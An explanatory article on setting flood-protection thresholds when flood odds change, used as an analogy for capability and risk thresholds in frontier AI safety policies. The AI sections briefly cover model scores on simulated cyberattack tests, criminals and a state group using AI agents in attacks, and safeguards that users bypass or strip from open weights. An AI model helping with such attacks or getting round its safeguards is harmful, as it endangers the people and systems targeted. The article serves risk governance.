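# Setting AI risk thresholds when the hazard keeps changing

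## What does a fixed safety threshold assume about the hazard?

A safety threshold is a level, fixed in advance, at which the people in charge of a dangerous activity must act, for example by raising a flood wall, shutting down a plant or withholding a product. Flood engineers and nuclear regulators have used such thresholds for decades, and since 2023 the companies that train the most advanced AI models have been writing them into their safety policies. Choosing a sensible threshold requires estimating how often the hazard will reach it. Flood engineers base that estimate largely on past records, which assumes that the future will resemble the past. That assumption has become less reliable on many rivers, and in AI both the technology and the people who misuse it change within months.

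### One flood wall

A hazard is a source of possible harm, described by how often events of each severity occur. For a town on the Big Piney River in Missouri that wants a flood wall, the hazard is the river and the frequency of floods of each height. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs more than 7,500 river gauges. Its *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that USGS scientists use the highest flow of each year at a gauge to estimate a flood's annual exceedance probability. This is the chance that a flood at least that large occurs in any one year. In the 1960s the federal government chose the flood with a 1% annual exceedance probability as the basis for national flood insurance, as a compromise between protecting the public and avoiding overly strict regulation.

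If the town adopts the same standard, the 1% flood becomes its design-basis event, the most severe event the wall must withstand without unacceptable harm. A larger flood is a beyond-design-basis event, and so is any kind of event the designers left out, such as the collapse of a dam upstream. The wall might survive either one, but nobody has shown that it would.

Engineers often restate the exceedance probability p as a return period T, the average number of years between events above the level:

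T = 1/p

With p = 0.01, T is 100 years, hence the "100-year flood". The name misleads people, because an average gap is no timetable. On the Embarras River in Illinois, USGS found that the gaps between "10-year floods" ranged from 4 to 28 years over a 98-year record. What a homeowner needs is the chance of at least one such flood over a stretch of n years. In any single year the river stays below the level with probability 1 − p. If the years are independent of one another, it stays below for n years running with probability (1 − p)^n, and so

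chance of at least one exceedance in n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A house at the edge of the 100-year floodplain has a 1% chance of flooding each year, so its chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. Over a century, the chance is 63%.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the design level for a tolerable lifetime risk. In *Design Life Level*, the statisticians Rootzén and Katz (2013) calculate that a structure must withstand the 975-year event to keep its chance of failure over a 50-year life to 5%, and the 4,975-year event to keep it to 1%. Dutch engineers have designed dikes to a 10,000-year level, which leaves about a 0.5% chance that the water will exceed that level in 50 years.

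These figures are all uncertain. For the 1% flood on the Big Piney, USGS gives a 90% range of 20.6 to 22.85 feet, so a 21-foot wall may or may not meet the standard. Engineers therefore add height above their best estimate. This extra height is one form of safety margin, the distance between the level at which people act and the level at which they expect harm. An evacuation rule can provide another. If water tops the wall at 24 feet and the town evacuates when it reaches 21, the margin is three feet.

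Every step so far used the same p. The engineers estimated it from decades of old peaks, applied it to next year, and then raised 1 − p to the nth power as though each coming year would be a fresh draw from one unchanging distribution. The assumption that the distribution doesn't change is called stationarity. The river can still vary unpredictably from year to year, as long as the odds stay the same, and each further year of data tightens the estimate of those odds. Under nonstationarity, the odds themselves change, for example because builders pave the land upstream, a new dam holds back water, or rainfall patterns shift. The older part of the record then describes conditions that no longer hold, and collecting more data can make the estimate more precise without making it more correct. A wall built as a 100-year wall can no longer be called one, even though its height hasn't changed, and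 the return period itself needs a new definition.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The AI counterpart of the town's flood standard is the frontier safety policy, in which a developer publishes its rules for testing its most advanced models and for the safeguards that the results require. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so by December 2025, and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives similar guidance. The usual worries are help with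 biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

Much of the confusion in the field comes from conflating two kinds of threshold. One kind, the risk threshold, limits the probability and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects this and other examples and sketches a possible AI version, in which the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

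A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards, such as the ability to significantly help a science graduate build a biological weapon. It stands in for a risk threshold because developers can test what a model does far more easily than they can estimate how many people it will hurt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the definition from an earlier Anthropic policy, which describes a capability threshold as a level, specified beforehand, that signals a meaningful increase in risk if safeguards stay the same, and therefore a need to upgrade them. Under this definition, the risk depends on the safeguards as well as the model.

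Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the more principled tool for deciding whether to release a model, but they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. Risk estimates for AI are unreliable, and a company whose release date depends on a low estimate has a strong incentive to produce one. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that a yes/no cut-off treats a model just under the line as safe and one just over it as risky, and offers no natural way to revise the judgement as evidence comes in. They prefer a network of linked probabilities that can be updated. The disagreement is about how far anyone can trust those probabilities, and at present Koessler and colleagues seem to have the stronger case, at least for the final decision. But their approach requires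 someone to keep checking that the capability threshold still corresponds to the same amount of harm.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the connection down for misuse. For each route by which an attacker might do damage,

expected annual harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm per success. Subtracting the same product for a world without the AI gives the harm that the AI adds. They then multiply the AI-enabled harm by a factor for the conditions of release. Public access through a company's servers counts as 1, restricted access as less, and a model whose weights anyone can download may count as more, since users can strip out its protections.

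A model's capability acts mostly through P, and partly through N if it brings in people who could not have mounted an attack before. The rest depends on attackers, defences, cost and access. Anterola and colleagues give a cyber example using a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, effective exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of what public access allows, which implies roughly $67 billion a year in added harm with public access. They chose most of the inputs themselves and call the results illustrative, so the dollar figures deserve little weight. The example's structure deserves more, because it shows that the same model, with the same test score, can fall on either side of a risk threshold depending on who can access it.

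### How far the comparison goes

There is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to fit a distribution. That is the main difference between a flood wall and an AI policy, and it affects everything else in the comparison. Item by item, the parts line up like this:

| Flood wall | Frontier AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Flood level | Model capability | High water does damage by itself; a capability for misuse needs a user |
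| Design-basis flood | Capability threshold | Only the flood comes with an annual probability |
| Wall height | Safeguards, such as refusals, access limits and protection of model weights | Attackers search for ways round safeguards |
| Extra height above the estimate | Safety margin | Feet have no obvious equivalent in capability |
| Record of annual peaks | Evaluations (tests of what a model can do) | A gauge measures real floods, an evaluation measures performance in a test |
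| Homes behind the wall | Everyone whom a misused or uncontrolled system could harm | The area at risk may have no boundary |

The row on records is the weakest. An evaluation is more like a laboratory measurement of how high water could rise than like a century of gauge readings, and it contains no information about frequency.

A few years without an AI catastrophe are also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the annual probability of a catastrophe were constant at 63%, there would still be a one in twenty chance of three consecutive years without one, because (1 − 0.63)^3 is about 0.05. After three such years, a statistician using the usual 95% confidence level could therefore rule out only annual probabilities above 63%. Even that limit depends on the probability staying constant, which nobody should assume for AI.

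Forecasters fall back on models and expert judgement, which Koessler and colleagues rate as less reliable than incident data. Data on smaller incidents helps a little, but databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack. *Dark Speculation* (2025) identifies a deeper obstacle. Analysts must list the possible events before they can assign probabilities to them, and with frontier AI, some of the relevant events may be ones nobody has imagined yet. Flood engineers rarely face this problem so severely, because they know they need to estimate the height of the water, even if they are unsure how high it will rise.

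The idea of a safety margin holds up better in the comparison, even if its numerical value does not. The EU's Code requires the margin to allow for improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that failed to reveal everything the model could do, and safeguards that users bypass or disable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that company frameworks often omit such margins.

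### Three things that can shift

"The odds have changed" has a fairly simple meaning for a river, but for AI it can mean several things at once. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, describes capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. On this account, risk arises from the interaction between what models can do, how threat actors behave, and how vulnerable real systems are. Any of the three can change while the others stay the same.

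Developers measure models' capabilities more closely than any other part of the hazard. One test puts a model inside a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In the results that Anterola and colleagues compiled, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, averaged 11. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April 2026 and completed the attack in six of ten attempts. GPT-4o had a tenth of the computing budget of the other two, so the comparison somewhat overstates the progress. Raising the budget tenfold improved results by as much as 59%, so a model's measured ability can rise after its evaluation without any change to the model.

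Who uses the models, and how, can shift just as fast. In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues compare two 2025 cases reported by Anthropic. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month, with a good deal of human direction. By November, Anthropic had described an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. The models had improved in the meantime, so the cases don't separate a change in use from a change in ability, but they do show attackers reorganising around the tool within a year. Legitimate use changes too, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) predicts that economic pressures will lead even developers and customers who start out cautious to give AI systems more permissions and put them in more sensitive places.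 If so, errors could do more harm, such as stopping a factory rather than spoiling a document.

Society's defences can also change, in either direction. In the model that Anterola and colleagues use, an attack succeeds only if every phase succeeds, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each phase. If an attacker using a given AI model has a 70% chance of getting through each of four phases, the whole attack has a 24% chance of success. If defenders then fix a weakness that cuts the chance at one phase to 10%, the overall chance drops to about 3%. The AI model's score on a capability test would not change, but a threshold that was right before the fix would now be too strict. If the defences weaken instead, the same threshold becomes too lax, again with no change in the score.

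A developer can catch the first kind of shift by rerunning its evaluations, but it will struggle to see the others in full. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on how many malicious actors there are, what those actors can do and where society is vulnerable.

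## What becomes of a 100-year event when the odds change every year?

When a river's flood odds stay constant, "100-year flood" has three equivalent definitions. The flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the average wait for it is 100 years, and the expected number of such floods in a century is one. An engineer who designs a flood wall from any of these definitions will build it to the same height. When the odds change every year, the definitions describe floods of different sizes, and the engineer has to decide which one fits the town's needs.

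Suppose the top of a wall stands at a level with a 1% exceedance probability this year, and the probability then grows by 3% a year, so that it is 1.03% next year and 1.06% the year after. In year t it is

p_t = 0.01 × 1.03^(t−1)

The annual probability of the flood rises slowly at first and doesn't pass 2% until year 25. By year 50 it has reached 4.3%, which would make this roughly a 23-year flood if the odds stayed constant at that level.

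### Three answers for one wall

With changing odds, the (1 − p)^n of the constant river becomes a product of different yearly chances, which hydrologists call the reliability:

R_n = (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

The lifetime risk is whatever remains, 1 − R_n. (Hydrologists often use "risk" in this way for a probability alone, without the damage.) For the example it works out as follows:

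| Year | Chance of a flood over the wall in that year | Chance of at least one by then | The same chance if p had stayed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 11% | 10% |
| 25 | 2.0% | 31% | 22% |
| 50 | 4.3% | 68% | 39.5% |
| 75 | 8.9% | 94% | 53% |
| 100 | 18.7% | 99.8% | 63% |

Ten years in, the trend has made almost no difference. Over a 50-year life it raises the risk from 39.5% to 68%.

The average wait takes a little more work. The first flood arrives in year x only if the river stays below the wall for x − 1 years and then tops it, which has probability R_(x−1) × p_x. Multiplying each year number by its probability and adding up gives the expected waiting time, and the sum simplifies to

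expected waiting time = 1 + R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + …

The wait always includes the first year, includes a second with probability R_1, a third with probability R_2, and so on. Adding these probabilities gives the expected wait in years, which is 100 with a constant 1% and about 39 in the example. In 1998, Olsen, Lambert and Haimes proposed using this expected wait as the return period for a changing climate. Salas and Obeysekera (2014), in *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk*, independently reached the same formula by letting the probabilities in the geometric distribution (the distribution of the number of tries until a first success) vary from year to year.

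Parey and colleagues, who were studying very high temperatures in France, counted events instead. On their definition, the 100-year level is the one for which the expected number of exceedances over the next 100 years equals one. The expected number is simply the sum of the yearly probabilities, so for the example wall the question is when that sum reaches one:

0.01 × (1.03^n − 1) / 0.03 = 1, so 1.03^n = 4 and n ≈ 47

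So the town can correctly calculate the wall's protection as 100-year based on this year's flood probability, 47-year based on the expected number of floods, or 39-year based on the average wait for a flood.

Rootzén and Katz point out that when the yearly probabilities are small, the counting definition implies a risk of about 63%, whatever the trend and however long the period. The reliability is close to e raised to minus the sum of the yearly probabilities. The definition sets that sum to one, so the reliability is about e^(−1), or 37%. An engineer who adopts the definition and designs for the structure's own life therefore accepts about a 63% chance of at least one exceedance, perhaps without noticing. That may be tolerable for a storm drain, but it is far too high for a dike protecting a city.

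### Why the waiting time runs past the end of the wall

The expected waiting time loses much of its usefulness as a replacement for the return period when a river's odds change, even though its definition still applies word for word. The average wait determines the probability of every other wait only if the odds are constant. A river with constant odds and a 39-year average wait would have a 23% chance of topping the wall within ten years, while the example river, with the same average wait, has an 11% chance.

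A more awkward problem is that the sum has no natural stopping point, so the wall's "return period" as computed today depends on what happens to the river after the wall may have gone. Suppose the engineers have the first 50 years right, so that the wall's 50-year risk is 68% whatever happens later. If the 3% growth continues after that, the average wait is 39 years. If the growth stops in year 50, the average wait is 42 years. If a new dam upstream brings the probability back to 1% from year 51, the average wait is 66 years.

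At the rarer levels that engineers use for important structures, the expected wait depends much more on what is assumed about the trend after the design life. Rootzén and Katz consider a hypothetical dike with a 5% chance of flooding during its 50-year life. The expected wait for a flood over the dike is 251 years if a mild upward trend continues indefinitely, and 788 years if the trend stops when the design life ends. For a higher dike with a 1% lifetime risk, the waits are 431 and 3,839 years. They offer these numbers only to show how sensitive the measure is.

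Computing the sum can also require probabilities for many years. Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, considered a 200-year event whose underlying storms become 0.01% more frequent each year. When they added up year numbers weighted by their probabilities, they needed 1,000 years to get within 3% of the answer, and the first 500 gave only 73% of it. The simplified sum above converges faster but still requires probabilities centuries ahead. For slow trends, they propose recalculating T = 1/p at each date. The error is roughly 5% when the return period changes by no more than a twentieth of a year per year. In the earlier 3% example, the return period initially shrinks by about three years per year, so this shortcut would be badly wrong.

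When the odds of a flood are falling, the average wait for one may be infinite. If the probability starts at 1% and shrinks by 3% a year, the yearly probabilities add up to only a third, even over an infinite future. There is then about a 72% chance that the flood never comes, which makes the average wait infinite. The risk over 50 years is still well defined, at 23%. With real records, whether the sum converges depends on the distribution that the analyst fits, and hydrologists have reported conflicting results. Yan, Xiong and colleagues tested this on Chinese rivers in *On the applicability of the expected waiting time method*. For stations with falling floods, they had to extend the calculation beyond ten million years in more than half of the cases. Distributions with heavier tails, in which very large floods are less rare, also needed longer extrapolations.

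### How a trend enters the distribution

Nobody observes p_t directly. Engineers infer it from a probability distribution for the highest water level of the year, and the usual choice is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which extreme-value theory singles out as the approximate form for the maximum of many observations. In year t, the chance that the highest level is no more than x is

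G_t(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ_t × (x − μ_t)/σ_t]^(−1/ξ_t) }

and p_t is 1 − G_t(x), with x set at the top of the wall. The location μ slides the whole distribution up or down. The scale σ stretches it, so a larger σ means more difference between ordinary years and bad ones. The shape ξ governs how quickly the odds fall away at extreme levels, with a positive value giving the heavier tail.

In a stationary model, all three parameters are constant. A nonstationary model lets one or more of them depend on time, for example μ_t = a + bt, or on a physical quantity such as rainfall. The analyst finds the values of a, b and the other parameters that make the recorded floods most probable, then compares models with and without a trend, usually with a penalty for each extra parameter. Hydrologists disagree about whether to fit such trends at all.

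The Gumbel distribution, the special case in which ξ is zero, shows where a 3% annual growth might come from. There the formula reduces to

G_t(x) = exp{ −exp[−(x − μ_t)/σ] }

If μ rises by b each year while σ stays constant, the inner exponential grows by a factor of e^(b/σ) a year, and p_t for a rare flood grows by very nearly the same factor. Setting the factor to 1.03 gives b ≈ 0.03σ. If σ is two feet on a river, the typical annual peak has to rise by only about 0.7 inches a year for the odds of every rare flood to grow by 3% a year. A gauge could easily record that rise for decades before anyone could tell it from ordinary variation. The uniform 3% is a simplification. If σ also changes, or ξ isn't zero, the odds can grow at different rates at different flood levels.

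TU Delft's *Return Period Under the Nonstationary Assumption*, a set of lecture notes, turns the formula round to find the level that has a chosen probability p in year t:

level_t = μ_t + (σ_t/ξ_t) × { [−ln(1 − p)]^(−ξ_t) − 1 }

This is the effective return level. If μ rises linearly and the other parameters stay fixed, the level for every p rises at the same rate. An engineer could keep the annual probability constant by raising the wall each year to match. Rootzén and Katz consider this impractical for most structures, since it would amount to redrawing the floodplain every year, but they recommend a chart of these levels where managers can adjust over time, as with the water level behind a dam.

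The estimates can be very imprecise. For Manjimup in Western Australia, where winters have been getting drier, Rootzén and Katz fitted a falling linear trend to the largest daily winter rainfall of each year from 1930 to 2004. They estimated that the level with a 5% chance of being exceeded at least once in 2011–2060 was 121 mm, with a standard error of 36 mm, which gives an approximate 95% range of 50 to 190 mm. This range assumes that the linear trend is right. A curved trend might fit the old data just as well but give quite different estimates by 2060, and the standard error doesn't account for that possibility.

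### Choosing a level for the years the wall must last

Rootzén and Katz proposed that the designer begin with the structure's life. The designer states the years of service and the acceptable chance of at least one exceedance in those years, r, and then solves for the level x at which

G_1(x) × G_2(x) × … × G_n(x) = 1 − r

They call the answer the Design Life Level. In their dike example, the location and scale parameters both start at 1 and rise by 0.002 a year, while the shape parameter stays at 0.1. For 2015–2064 and a 5% risk, the level is 11.5 metres. An engineer who assumed the 2015 climate would last would build to the 975-year level of 10.9 metres, where the true 50-year risk would be about 6.5%. A dike meant for 2065–2114 would need to be 12.6 metres high for the same 5% risk, so the designer has to specify the dates of the service life as well as its length.

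Their minimax variant limits the probability in the worst single year. To keep the chance below 0.1% in every year from 2015 to 2064, the same dike must be 12.0 metres high. That is half a metre above the Design Life Level, even though a 5% risk spread over 50 years also averages roughly 0.1% a year. When the risk is rising, the worst year is the last one, so this criterion mostly protects people living behind the dike near the end of its life. A lifetime total can hide how high their risk is. In an extreme case from Rootzén and Katz, the chance that the temperature in Fort Collins, Colorado, stays above 24°F for an entire winter rises from negligible in 2021 to 2.1% in 2100.

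Two later proposals try to keep the familiar "100-year" label while still looking only at the structure's life. Equivalent reliability, which Hu and colleagues put forward in 2018, gives the wall the same lifetime reliability that an m-year design would have had with constant odds:

(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n) = (1 − 1/m)^n

The average design life level, which Yan and colleagues proposed in 2017, instead sets the average annual probability over the structure's life equal to 1/m. The two usually give nearly the same answer because, when the probabilities are small, one minus the product of the terms (1 − p_t) nearly equals the sum of the p_t, and the average is that sum divided by n.

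Suppose the town on the example river wants "100-year protection" for 50 years, and the odds of a flood reaching any given level grow by 3% a year throughout the period each calculation covers. The table gives the wall's height as the rarity, at today's odds, of the largest flood it would withstand.

| Criterion | What it holds constant | Years of trend needed | Flood to withstand, at today's odds | 50-year risk |
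|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the trend | This year's probability, 1% | None | 1 in 100 | 68% |
| Average design life level | Average annual probability, 1% | 50 | About 1 in 225 | 39.5% |
| Equivalent reliability | Lifetime risk of an old 100-year wall | 50 | About 1 in 225 | 39.5% |
| Minimax design life level | Highest annual probability, 1% | 50 | About 1 in 425 | 23% |
| Expected number of exceedances | One expected in 100 years | 100 | About 1 in 600 | 17% |
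| Expected waiting time | Average wait of 100 years | More than 150 | About 1 in 1,000 | 11% |
| Design Life Level at 5% | Lifetime risk, 5% | 50 | About 1 in 2,200 | 5% |

On the Gumbel river with σ of two feet, equivalent reliability would add about 1.6 feet to the old 100-year wall, and an average wait of 100 years would add about 4.6 feet. Every row except the bottom one could be labeled "100-year". The bottom row, the Design Life Level, is included for contrast because someone has to choose its risk level, here 5%. At 39.5%, it would match equivalent reliability exactly.

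That comparison also shows a weakness in equivalent reliability. The 39.5% chance of flooding comes from applying a 1% annual standard to a 50-year life, and probably no one ever judged it to be the right amount of risk. The method keeps this old compromise even though the river is changing. That may suit a town that was content with its old level of protection, and it spares officials an argument about how much risk to accept.

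Yan and colleagues found the same ordering on real rivers, for a structure in service from 2015 to 2064. At Dahuangjiangkou, a station in the Pearl River basin where floods have been growing, the waiting-time method gave larger design floods than the counting method. For return periods of 50 to 100 years, both gave larger design floods, with wider confidence intervals, than equivalent reliability and average design life level, which gave almost identical results. At Huaxian in the Weihe basin, where floods have been shrinking, the waiting-time method gave the smallest design flood. This second result is more worrying for safety, because a town using the method could build a lower wall today on the strength of improvements expected after the wall is gone. Yan and colleagues recommend equivalent reliability and average design life level, which count only the years within the design life.

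### A case from the Truckee River

The Truckee River runs from the Sierra Nevada above Lake Tahoe through Reno, Nevada. In *Climate change and non-stationary flood risk for the upper Truckee River basin* (2015), Condon, Gangopadhyay and Pruitt used the design-life method to calculate lifetime flood risk from climate projections at two gauges on the river, Farad and Reno.

Upstream dams had altered the flows in the gauge records, so they could not simply fit a trend to them. They used a hydrological model to simulate the river without its dams for 1950–1999, and checked the simulation against US Army Corps of Engineers estimates of unregulated flow in past floods. They then fitted a GEV distribution to the highest flow of each month from November to April, when all nine of the river's major 20th-century floods occurred. The largest, in January 1997, followed warm rain on a snowpack about 180%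 of its normal size. For that reason, the distribution's parameters depend on each month's precipitation and average temperature, and not directly on the calendar year.

They ran the fitted model on 234 projections of temperature and precipitation from 37 climate models. Each projection gave a changing series of exceedance probabilities, which they combined using the product formula above to get the chance of a given flood over a period. Compared with 1950–1999, flood risk at the two gauges rises by 10–20% for 2000–2050 and by 30–50% for 2050–2099.

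The direction of change is more certain than its size. Condon and colleagues found that small changes in the inputs strongly affected the model's parameters, but risk still increased over time. Their figures are for a river without flood control, and they leave out urban growth, which accompanied the largest flood increases elsewhere in the United States. Tying the flood distribution to the weather is better than extending a straight line through past peaks, because it gives a physical reason for the odds to change. But it assumes that a given month of rain and warmth will produce the same distribution of floods in 2090 as it did in 1960. This is more plausible than assuming that the floods themselves are stationary, but harder to check.

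### The case against average return periods

Some hydrologists would give up the average return period altogether. In *Reliability, return periods, and risk under nonstationarity*, Read and Vogel (2015) recommend replacing it with reliability over a planning horizon (the years for which a decision has to hold), even for a river with constant odds. The average return period ignores how long the structure must last, it may be a poor guide to when the next flood will come, and planners in other parts of water management rarely use anything like it. A trend makes each of these faults worse, because the waiting time then follows a more complicated distribution that its average does little to describe. Serinaldi (2015) made a similar case in *Dismissing return periods!*, arguing that people already misread the concept when conditions are constant and that extending it to changing conditions creates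 new sources of error. Serinaldi preferred annual exceedance probabilities and the risk of failure over a design life.

Other professions already work this way. Earthquake engineers design new buildings for a level of shaking with a 2% chance of exceedance in 50 years. They could call this the 2,475-year earthquake, but Vogel argues in EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy* that it is more useful to state the 98% reliability over 50 years. Financial planners likewise look for a 95% chance that a client's savings will last through a 30-year retirement. In *Hazard function theory for nonstationary natural hazards* (2016), Read and Vogel apply survival analysis, which statisticians in medicine, insurance and manufacturing have long used for risks that change with time. In those terms, p_t resembles a death rate that rises with age, and reliability is the chance of surviving to a given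 date. An insurer pricing a 20-year policy needs to know the customer's chance of surviving those 20 years, which life expectancy alone doesn't provide.

The return period still has defenders, and not only because it is convenient. In *One hundred years of return period* (2015), Volpi and colleagues consider rivers on which one year's flood is correlated with the next. They agree that the ordinary return period can mislead there, because correlation changes the distribution of waiting times even when the average stays the same. They propose an "equivalent return period" that controls the probability of failure and still conveys how rare an event is. The same idea works when the odds change over time. A river with constant odds and a 68% risk over 50 years would have a return period of about 44 years, so an engineer could tell the town that its 100-year wall is, for this purpose, a 44-year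 wall. People would probably understand that more readily than a product of fifty probabilities. But the 44 holds only for this 50-year life, and quoting it without that condition would bring back the old confusion.

 

Lifetime risk avoids that difficulty because anyone stating it has to name the period. The dates of the period matter as much as its length. If the example wall is still standing at its original height after 50 years and the trend has continued, its risk over the next 50 years is above 99%. A frontier safety policy that sets a capability threshold without saying how long it should hold also leaves out the period, in a field where the odds may change much faster than 3% a year.

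Adopting lifetime risk would still take more than a change of formula. Rootzén and Katz note that somebody has to choose the acceptable probability, ideally by weighing costs and benefits over the whole design life, and that existing laws and political arrangements may stand in the way. Yan and colleagues add that engineers and officials have used return periods for decades and trust them. A lifetime standard would require someone to ask the town what chance of flooding it would accept over 50 years, a question an engineer can skip under a 1% annual standard.

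## Do flood engineers forecast the trend or leave room to adapt?

The lifetime risk of a flood wall depends on the chance of flooding in each year it will stand, which nobody knows in advance. Engineers can forecast those chances, either by fitting a trend to past floods or by taking one from a climate model, and build to the forecast. Or they can build a wall that will be easy to raise later and keep monitoring water levels. Hydrologists have argued about this choice since 2008, and the agencies that write flood rules have made it in quite different ways.

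### Is stationarity dead?

The argument began with *Stationarity is dead* by Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), a two-page article in *Science*. It concluded that climate change was now large and widespread enough that water planners should stop assuming stationarity by default. The world was then spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of it meant to last for decades. Planners had defended the assumption by pointing out how vague climate projections were, but Milly and colleagues argued that this was no longer a good enough reason to keep it. They called for a replacement but did not have one ready.

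Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, replied that stationarity was immortal. They argued partly that stationarity is a property of a mathematical model, not of a river, and that anyone who calls a model nonstationary has to state how its statistics change with time. If nobody can specify the change, the modeller can only treat it as one more source of randomness, which gives a stationary model with a wider spread. In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015), the original group called this a matter of semantics. They had meant that quantities such as annual streamflow no longer follow a fixed probability distribution, and did not object to using stationarity to describe the random part of a model.

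The critics' more practical point is that a slow random fluctuation can look exactly like a lasting change. In a conference talk, *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal* (2015), Koutsoyiannis and Montanari showed an artificial series of 100 values that averaged 1.8 for the first 70 steps and 3.5 after that. In a gauge record, this would look like a lasting increase. But they had produced the series by repeatedly drawing a random level and holding it for a random time that averaged 50 steps, then adding a little noise. Over 1,000 steps, the level jumps up and down many times. If an analyst treats the jumps as a known function of time, only the noise is left unexplained, and the variance is 0.04 instead of the 0.38 it would be if the jumps were treated as random. Mistaking a fluctuation for a predictable change can therefore make the future look safer than it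 is.

Real records can be just as ambiguous. *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (2017) divided the tide-gauge record at Delfzijl in the Netherlands into overlapping 30-year blocks and fitted a stationary model to each. The estimated 100-year water level ranged from 412 to 490 cm across the blocks, which the paper treats as evidence that the odds of extreme water levels had changed. But the 90% ranges for the individual blocks were 146 to 285 cm wide, far more than the 78 cm between the highest and lowest estimates, so a sceptic could attribute the whole difference to chance.

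### When fitting a trend makes the estimate worse

An estimate can be wrong because of bias, a consistent error in one direction, or variance, the scatter that comes from which floods happened to occur during the record. Ignoring a real trend causes bias. Fitting the trend removes that bias but adds variance, because the engineer has to estimate one more quantity from the same few floods. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis want engineers to compare the total error of each approach before choosing one.

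The example river from the last section shows how the comparison works. Its typical annual peak rises by 0.06 feet a year, the trend behind the 3% annual growth in its flood odds. Individual peaks scatter around the rising line with a standard deviation of about 2.6 feet. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate the typical peak 25 years after the record ends, and can either take the average of all the recorded peaks or extend a straight line fitted to them. The expected squared errors are

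ignoring the trend: (b × d)² + s²/n

fitting the trend: (e × d)² + s²/n

Here b is the true rise per year, s is the scatter, n is the number of years on record, and d is the number of years from the middle of the record to the target date. The remaining term, e, is the standard error of the fitted slope, or how far off the estimated rise per year is likely to be:

e = s × √(12/(n³ − n))

The two errors differ only in one term, which is the true trend (b) for the plain average and the typical error in measuring that trend (e) for the fitted trend. So the fitted trend gives the better estimate when b is larger than e, and the plain average does when b is smaller. Looking further ahead widens the gap between the methods but doesn't change which is more accurate.

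The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in feet. It includes a river with a slower trend, where the odds of rare floods grow by 1% a year.

| Years of record | Ignoring a 3% trend | Ignoring a 1% trend | Fitting a trend, on either river |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

With 20 years of data, the engineer makes a smaller error by ignoring even the 3% trend, although the trend is real. With 50 years, fitting the 3% trend cuts the error by more than half, but the 1% trend is still not worth fitting. The error from ignoring the 3% trend increases as the record gets longer, because the extra years are older.

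These figures make the fitted line look better than it should, because they assume the trend is and will stay straight. They also assume the years are independent, and slow fluctuations of the kind Koutsoyiannis and Montanari describe would make the slope harder to measure. On the other hand, squared error treats a wall two feet too low as no worse than one two feet too high, though the low wall might be worse for the people living behind it.

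*Estimating Non-stationary Flood Risk in a Changing Climate* (Yu, Cohn and Stedinger, 2015) used simulations to compare ways of estimating the 100-year flood 25 and 50 years ahead. The best method used the true trend, which engineers wouldn't know in practice. Estimating the trend from the record beat the stationary method, which assumes no trend, only when the trend was at least 0.5% a year. Two simpler methods, using only the latest 30 years of data and adding a flat 25% to the stationary estimate, were often inaccurate.

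### Tests on real rivers

In *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* (2017), Luke, Vrugt and colleagues tested the methods on 1,250 flood records from the United States. They fitted each model to the first half of a record and checked its predictions against the second half. Stationary predictions did best overall, and extending the fitted trend was rarely the best choice. For rivers whose watersheds had physically changed during the first half, for example through human activity, the best method was "updated stationary", which fits a trend, takes its value at the end of the first half, and assumes that the flood odds will stay at that value.

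*Return Levels under Nonstationarity*, a 2019 paper in the *Journal of Hydrologic Engineering*, compared the design measures from the last section with their stationary counterparts, allowing for the uncertainty in both. The measures included the expected waiting time, the expected number of events and the Design Life Level. At one river site, the stationary 100-year flood was 32% smaller than the flood based on expected waiting time and 29% smaller than the one based on the expected number of events, but neither difference was statistically significant. The more complex models also made the range of uncertainty in the design levels at least twice as wide.

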